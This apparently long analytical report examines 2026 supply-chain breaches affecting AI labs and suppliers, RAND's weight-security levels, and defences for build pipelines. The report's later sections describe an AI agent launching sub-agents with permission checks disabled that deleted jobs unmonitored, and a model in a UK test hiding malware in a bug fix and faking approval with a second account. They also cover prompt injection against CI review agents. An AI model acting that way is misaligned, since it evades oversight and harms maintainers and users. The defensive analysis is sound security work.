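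The attack could have reached Mistral without anyone targeting it. OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a worm that steals credentials and then spreads to every package it can reach. The same thing might have happened to any company whose developer could publish one of its packages.

TeamPCP, the group behind the worm, then offered about 450 of Mistral's repositories for sale. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the group asked $25,000 for five gigabytes of code, which it said Mistral used to train, test and deliver models. The group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody paid within a week.

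Mistral confirmed that the attackers got into a system for managing its code. It said the affected data wasn't part of its core repositories, and that its hosted services, users' data and research environments were safe. Its advisory, closed on 14 May, mentions no stolen code and reports no effect on its "global infrastructure". Both statements can be true if Mistral doesn't count the code-management system as infrastructure of that kind, but a customer who read only the advisory would have missed the more serious loss.

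By the time of the sale, TeamPCP evidently knew it had Mistral's code and thought the name would attract a buyer. In that sense it chose Mistral, but only after the worm had infected the company. TeamPCP may have advertised whatever looked saleable, so this doesn't show that anyone went looking for Mistral among the infected companies.

TeamPCP asked for $25,000, a thousandth of what FulcrumSec demanded from Novo Nordisk. A competitor or a government might have paid far more for files that really explained how a leading lab trains its models. Either the files were less valuable than the advertisement suggested, which would agree with Mistral's account, or TeamPCP was poor at judging and selling what it had stolen. The second explanation is also plausible, since TeamPCP's alleged leader complained about money.

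According to a press summary in Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media*, Mistral denied a new claim in September that its full source code was for sale, and said an investigation had found no evidence of a compromise. An advertisement for a lab's secrets is therefore weak evidence that anyone has stolen them.

### Mercor: a supplier to several labs

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so an attacker who got into Mercor might learn something about several labs at once.

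Mercor was using LiteLLM when TeamPCP poisoned it. In Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which it filed with the state of Massachusetts, the company said the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems from 24 to 30 March. The intruder was therefore inside on the day the poisoned versions appeared. (The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates those versions to 27 March, but that was the day of the Telnyx attack.)

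Lapsus$, one of TeamPCP's extortion partners, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, the group published samples, including what looked like internal messages, support tickets and two videos of Mercor's AI talking to contractors. Mercor confirmed part of the story in June, when it finished its investigation.

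| | Claimed by the thieves or in court | Confirmed by Mercor |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | About 4 terabytes | The intruder downloaded data, amount not given |
| Source code | 939 gigabytes | Not addressed |
| Personal data | A 211-gigabyte user database and about 3 terabytes of interviews and identity documents, affecting more than 40,000 people | Sensitive data about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
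| Labs' information | Possibly details of how they train models | A "very limited" effect on customers' information |

The two accounts of the personal data may not conflict. Forty thousand people would be less than 1% of Mercor's experts, so the company could fairly call them a very limited subset. The breach would still be serious for those whose identity documents were exposed.

The labs had more reason to worry about the last row. The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that Mercor might have held details of how its customers select data, instruct data labelers and plan training. A rival could learn a good deal from such instructions without seeing a model. Mercor (2026) said the effect was small because many customers do this work on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check this claim because Mercor shared each customer's findings only with that customer.

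Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta later ended the relationship after a security review.

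That seems inconsistent with Mercor's announcement on 25 June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. Perhaps Mercor no longer counted Meta. The breach doesn't seem to have hurt its business much otherwise. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the company was in talks to double its valuation. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that its annualised revenue rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026. Mercor still faces several lawsuits over the breach and its handling of contractors' data, and it denies the allegations.

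### Did somebody pick Mercor?

Of the four cases, only Mercor's has a well-documented follow-on attack, in which an intruder spent days inside the company's systems. Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected, which fairly describes the first stage. Far fewer of those companies are known to have lost data on a similar scale, so something must have set Mercor apart.

Mercor's credentials may have opened more systems than other companies' did, or Mercor may have replaced them more slowly. In either case, an intruder who tried every stolen credential would have ended up in Mercor's systems without caring who owned them. An intruder who recognised the name of a startup worth $10 billion might also have stayed longer and copied more.

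The intruder seems to have taken whatever was there, and is less likely to have been after the labs' training methods. By the thieves' own figures, nearly three-quarters of the data was recorded interviews and identity documents. These are useful for extortion and fraud, but a thief who wanted to know how OpenAI trains its models would have had little reason to copy three terabytes of them.

It is also unclear who the intruder was. Wiz, quoted by The Hacker News, thought the quick use of the stolen keys suggested the original thieves were responsible, but couldn't rule out that they had shared the keys. Lapsus$ claimed the theft, while the plaintiffs in one lawsuit say TeamPCP did, according to Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*. If Lapsus$ joined only for the extortion, it chose Mercor from a set of companies that somebody else had already robbed.

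### The other labs

Meta had its own breach in 2026. *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 13 October that hackers had used stolen credentials to enter Meta's GitHub repositories. They took source code and the personal data of 1,500 people, most of them employees in the United States.

This is a more serious loss of code than OpenAI reported, and somebody clearly used the credentials. The timing doesn't establish that they were stolen in the GhostAction wave, which had reached tens of thousands of repositories a few days before the news. Companies often announce a breach long after it happens, and stolen credentials can also come from phishing or an infected laptop. Unless someone traces the credentials to a build platform, we can't use this case to learn how attackers sort what they steal from one.

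Anthropic has also had source code exposed. An automated summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* discusses that leak together with the Mercor breach but notes that the leak wasn't a hack, so no attacker chose Anthropic as a target.

Anthropic, Google and xAI don't appear to have announced any theft of their own secrets in these campaigns. They may still have had secrets stolen, because the public mostly hears from companies that have to tell somebody, as with CircleCI's customers. OpenAI had to tell Mac users to update, Mistral had to warn people who might have installed its poisoned packages, and Mercor had to notify people whose personal data it had lost.

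### "Rather than any single company"

OpenAI wrote in its account of the TanStack attack that attackers are increasingly targeting shared tools "rather than any single company". This view suits OpenAI because it makes the incident look like bad luck, but it also fits the evidence about the thefts well. Nobody has found malicious code in Axios, TanStack or LiteLLM that looked for a lab by name, the way the code in tj-actions looked for Coinbase.

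Two incidents at OpenAI within six weeks are also only weak evidence against the idea that labs were swept up by chance. Suppose that each attack of this kind has a 5% chance of catching any particular lab, independently of the others. Ten attacks would then catch a given lab at least once 40% of the time, and at least one of four labs 87% of the time. The 5% is invented, but the true figure could easily be higher, because labs write a lot of software with popular open-source tools and build it often.

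But OpenAI's contrast covers only the theft. The attacker who stole the Heroku and Travis CI tokens singled out npm only afterward. If that attack had ended with the theft, it would have looked as indiscriminate as the TanStack attack.

Attackers can also favour an industry by choosing which tool to compromise, as the NotPetya attackers did when they reached Ukrainian businesses through M.E.Doc. LiteLLM connects programs to AI models, so its users are more likely than most to be AI companies or to hold keys for AI services. Even a thief who picked at random from LiteLLM's victims would hit many AI companies, which makes Mercor's presence among them less surprising.

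TeamPCP found LiteLLM's publishing token among the secrets it had stolen through Trivy, and the tool's popularity would have been reason enough to poison it, so the attack doesn't show that the group was trying to reach the AI industry. Brett Leatherman of the FBI, quoted by The Hacker News, thought the group was deliberately targeting security tools because customers give them so much access, which suggests it cared more about how much access a target offered than about who owned it.

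So the labs' secrets were probably swept up, and the only evidence that attackers later chose a victim comes from the Mistral auction and perhaps the Mercor intrusion. There is no good sign in either case that they wanted an AI company more than any other well-known company.

That could change without a new breach. Larsen and colleagues warned in March that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets might be circulating after the recent attacks. An attacker targeting one lab could search them for the lab's name and those of its suppliers. If the lab had already replaced its keys, it might see only a single failed login.

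## What stands between a stolen build secret and a lab's model weights

An old key that still works lets an attacker log in at one lab, but most build secrets give access to code rather than AI models. Security researchers worry most about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. None of the labs hit by the 2026 attacks has reported any stolen weights.

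### What a lab's build secrets could open

| What the attacker wants | Secret that might help | What else stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A code-hosting token | Limits on which repositories the token opens |
| Training methods | The same token, for the part that exists as code | Separate logins for documents, messages and experiment records |
| Signed applications | A signing key, or control of the job that signs | The need for a way to deliver the false program |
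| Cloud accounts | A cloud key | Limits on what the key can do and where it works from |
| Weights | A cloud key or a researcher's login, if either reaches the machines that hold them | A second person's approval, restricted software for using the weights, and limits on outgoing data |

Labs differ in which of these barriers they have. Source code usually has the weakest protection, because programmers need access to it all day. At Grafana, one missed credential was enough to copy every repository. Code can also contain keys to other systems, as npm's did in 2022, so an attacker who starts with a code-hosting token may get into a cloud account.

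It is harder to restrict access to training methods than to weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and few people ever need to copy them whole. Knowledge of training methods, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal some of it. A build breach would expose only the part in the code, but a rival lab might learn a good deal from that.

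### RAND's five levels

Most of the terms in this debate come from RAND (2024), a study of how attackers might steal model weights. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 methods of attack. One is using exposed credentials. Three others go through suppliers: the services and equipment a lab uses, the outside code in its software, and vendors with access to its information. A breach of a build platform can involve several of these methods at once.

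RAND sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and described a level of security that would probably stop each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a barrier added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks on everyone at random | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
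| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use |

The security level a lab needs depends partly on how much an attacker wants to breach it. RAND puts capable hacking groups in its second class of attacker when their attacks are untargeted or low-priority, and many famous criminal groups in its third. Defending against a state's ordinary operations takes SL4, and defending against its top-priority ones takes SL5. A lab swept up in a mass breach might therefore be safe at SL2 until somebody noticed its name and decided to put more effort into attacking it.

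These levels are based on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not achievable in 2024.

### What the labs promise, and against whom

In May 2025 Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Its February 2026 risk report listed supply-chain attacks as one of six categories of threat to the weights. But Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, about ten non-state groups with state-like resources, and state-sponsored programmes that "specifically target us". That last exclusion applies only to states that have chosen the company as a target, though elsewhere in the same document Anthropic says the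 protections cover only non-state attackers.

The company's next risk report, in August, still excluded state attackers with novel exploits, according to a security commentator's reading of it, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic said no frontier developer currently meets that standard, and it expects protecting model weights to get harder. New computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, AI is improving faster than defences are, and stealing weights becomes more attractive as labs close off easier ways to copy a model's abilities.

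Anthropic's stated security ambitions exceed its current protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that the company recommends RAND's SL4 for the industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the security goals on the company's public roadmap are not hard commitments. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had met one of those goals by starting unusually ambitious security research projects.

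OpenAI announced stricter controls in August 2026, after tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. The controls included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection and encryption for weights.

Anthropic lists ten notable controls on its model weights, but in the August report it redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, as rud.is observed. The redactions are reasonable, since the caveats would help an attacker, but without them outsiders can't tell how strong the controls are.

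Suppliers can also give outsiders access that a lab never intended. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of the tip and said nobody had taken weights. An API key lets its holder send requests to a model but not copy it, so this was a much smaller loss than a theft of weights would have been.

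Cloud providers are a bigger worry, because they run the machines that store the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique by an outsider, argues that corporate spies at Amazon or Google could extract Claude's weights fairly easily, though at great risk to their employers' business and reputation. The argument is about what those companies could do, and the risk to their business gives them a strong reason not to try.

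### Can a developer's login reach the weights?

One view is that a developer's stolen credentials would not be enough to reach the weights, because a lab can keep them in a separate environment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for this and acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The weights would be in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Only code that had passed testing and had a valid signature could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft "even if other security measures fail".

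This is a preliminary draft, and the task force behind it wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to get there. Anthropic already applies some of the ideas by limiting outgoing data, separating its more sensitive networks and requiring a second employee to approve access to weights.

The opposing view is that developers' access is the most likely way in, because training a model, running it and studying its internals all require direct access to the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said weights couldn't be secure unless a lab cut the number of people with access to perhaps a few dozen. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though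 labs would probably stop this. A lab that allows it doesn't meet one of the measures RAND assigned to SL2.

An incident in Anthropic's August report also suggests that a developer's access can reach further than a lab expects. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, so the company found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes this was an accident, but an intruder using that employee's access might have been just as hard to spot.

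Even complete isolation would leave a route through the build pipeline. If only signed code can run next to the weights, somebody has to build and sign that code, and it may contain outside components. A poisoned component that passed the tests would enter the enclave with a valid signature. The limit on outgoing traffic would then have to stop it from sending out terabytes of data. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others said they would fail to stop theft and would get in the way of legitimate work.

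The second view is clearly right about source code and the training methods written into it, which developers work with every day. For weights, it depends on details that labs mostly keep private, such as how many copies exist and whether the code running beside them comes from the ordinary build pipeline. The lack of a reported weight theft in 2026 is only weak evidence that weights are isolated, because the thieves showed no sign of looking for them. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

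### Keeping malicious code out of the build

A lab's first chance to stop the attack is to keep the poisoned tool out of its own pipeline. It can do this by fixing the exact version of each outside component and setting a minimum release age for packages. A one-day minimum would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March as well as those of Axios.

A waiting period before installing new versions works only if somebody else installs the bad version first and notices. Nobody caught Codecov's altered script for two months. Waiting is weakest against code written for one victim. The first malicious version of tj-actions/changed-files looked for a Coinbase repository, so other users had little chance of noticing it, however long Coinbase waited. Waiting also delays security fixes unless the lab makes exceptions for urgent ones, and an attacker can label a malicious release as an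 urgent fix.

Pinning a component to a fixed version doesn't help if the component downloads other code when it runs, as Codecov's GitHub Action did. Either setting also has to be applied to every machine, and OpenAI had not yet applied its new protections to the two computers infected through TanStack.

### Limiting what one step can do

If malicious code gets into a job, narrow permissions can limit what else in the job it can use. GitHub sets the permissions of its automatic token for a whole job, so a step that only needs to read a file list may also be able to change the code. In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2026) examined 12,915 jobs from popular projects and found that 46.3% had more permissions than they needed.

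Their tool keeps the real token away from the steps. Each step gets a stand-in that identifies it, and a separate controller forwards only the requests that the step's rules allow. In tests on 42 jobs with excess permissions, this removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had held it. Steps took 7.9% longer on average, which is a small delay for most projects.

However, the tool protects only GitHub's job token. Cloud keys and personal access tokens, the secrets most likely to give an attacker access beyond the repository, remain as exposed as before. A malicious step can also alter a file that a later step is allowed to publish. Moazen and colleagues built the tool on self-hosted runners, so a project that uses GitHub's own runners would have to switch.

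### Keeping signing apart from building

A lab can put its signing key in a separate system that receives the finished program, checks it and signs it. Malicious code in the build job then can't copy the key. OpenAI's Mac signing workflow lacked this separation when it ran the compromised Axios library.

Keeping the signing key on a separate system protects the key, but that system may still sign whatever a compromised build job sends. TanStack's malicious packages carried valid proof of origin for much the same reason. The signing system needs an independent check before it signs, such as a second build on a clean machine that should produce an identical file, or a person's approval of each release. Both checks slow down a company that releases software every day.

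### A one-hour token against two attackers

Short-lived credentials and sessions limit how long a thief can use them. Anthropic, for example, requires people with privileged cloud access to log in again every hour.

Suppose a lab's system issues a token that lasts one hour, and malicious code copies it ten minutes later. The token gives access to 5 gigabytes of source code and 2 terabytes of weights, and the lab limits outgoing data to 100 megabits a second. One attacker saves the token to sort later and returns after 60 hours, the length of the gap at Grafana. Another attacker has a program that uses it immediately.

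| | Returns after 60 hours | Uses it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time left on the token | None, since it expired 59 hours and 10 minutes earlier | 50 minutes |
| Source code copied | None | All of it, in under seven minutes |
| Weights copied | None | 37.5 gigabytes, or just under 2% |

Token expiry fully stops the first attacker. It doesn't protect the code from the second attacker, and it protects the weights only when combined with the limit on outgoing data. Under that limit, copying all the weights would take about 44 hours, so the attacker would need to renew access dozens of times. Without it, a connection of about 5.3 gigabits a second could copy them all before the token expired.

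The second attacker could also use the 50 minutes to create a credential that lasts longer, as the wfx-loot attacker did in victims' Amazon accounts. A short-lived token therefore shouldn't have permission to create new credentials.

Expiry works best against attackers who steal tokens first and choose victims later, because sorting takes time. An attacker who has already chosen a lab can have a program ready to use the token before it expires. For this case, Anthropic also rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations. This is meant to make a stolen token useless on the attacker's own computers, but it would help less if the malicious code used the token from a machine on the approved network.

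### Decoys that reveal a thief

A decoy credential alerts its owner when somebody tries to use it. The Stack (2023) reported that after the CircleCI breach, customers discovered through decoys that somebody was trying cloud keys they had stored there. The decoy mentioned earlier was used on 27 December, eight days before CircleCI emailed its customers. If a decoy is stored in only one place, its owner also learns where the leak was.

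Decoy keys make it risky to try stolen keys, though they don't prevent the theft itself. That risk matters most to an attacker who has many stolen keys to lose. Someone who reads the stolen files carefully and tries a single real key may never use a decoy, and an alert over Christmas achieves little if nobody acts on it. But an attacker who sorts by name will probably try a key that appears to belong to a famous AI company early on, so a decoy with the lab's name on it should give an early warning.

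### AI agents inside the build system

Many projects now let an AI agent review proposed changes as part of the build. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that used Anthropic's agent in September 2026, and a few thousand more that used OpenAI's or Google's. The agent reads text from strangers while holding credentials for the repository. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger hides instructions in that text, and if the agent follows them, it may reveal a secret or approve malicious code.

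Isbarov and colleagues tested eleven attacks on working GitHub pipelines, using temporary repositories and agents from four providers. In the configurations tested, each provider's agents were vulnerable to at least one serious attack. The worst weaknesses came from how the pipeline was set up. Material from a stranger's unapproved change could reach the agent as if the project's owner had written it, so a model trained to distrust strangers' comments could still follow instructions in it.

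Three existing simulators missed most of the 14 attack routes that worked in real pipelines. The best one marked ten as safe, and the other two missed all 14. Their designers hadn't built them for this purpose, but a lab that relied on such tests could badly misjudge how safe its own pipeline is.

A maintainer can block these attacks by refusing to let the agent run on a suspicious change. But that removes much of the point of an automatic reviewer, and a maintainer who misses the hidden text and approves the run is as exposed as before.

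Agents also make it easier to target one organisation. The Coinbase attacker had to work through three other projects to get malicious code into agentkit's pipeline. If a company's public repository has an automatic reviewer, an attacker can send text directly to it, without compromising a shared tool and alerting thousands of other users.

AI models can also attempt supply-chain attacks themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten runs a model acted against real targets. In the most serious case, rud.is reports, Anthropic's Mythos 5 hid malware in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to make the change look approved. The model had found the project by keyword search and picked the wrong one, much as the SolarWinds attackers seem to have done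 when they picked a window maker in West Virginia.

### No safety in numbers

A company can hope to be overlooked among thousands of other victims if the attacker opens the stolen secrets in random order. In the earlier invented example, an attacker with 10,000 sets of credentials got through about 100 on average before being discovered, so any one owner had roughly a 1% chance of being among them.

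If the attacker first sorts the sets by name and a lab comes tenth, only nine others must be tried before it. At a 1% risk of discovery each time, the attacker has a 91% chance of getting through those nine undiscovered. Doubling the number of victims to 20,000 would halve the odds of being reached for a company in the random pile, but it would hardly help the lab, because few of the extra victims would rank above it.

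Attackers also pass stolen secrets to one another. If five groups have copies of the same secrets, and each independently has a 20% chance of pursuing the lab, the chance that at least one does is 67%. The lab can't control how many groups have copies or what interests them, but it can replace its keys before they look through the stolen secrets.
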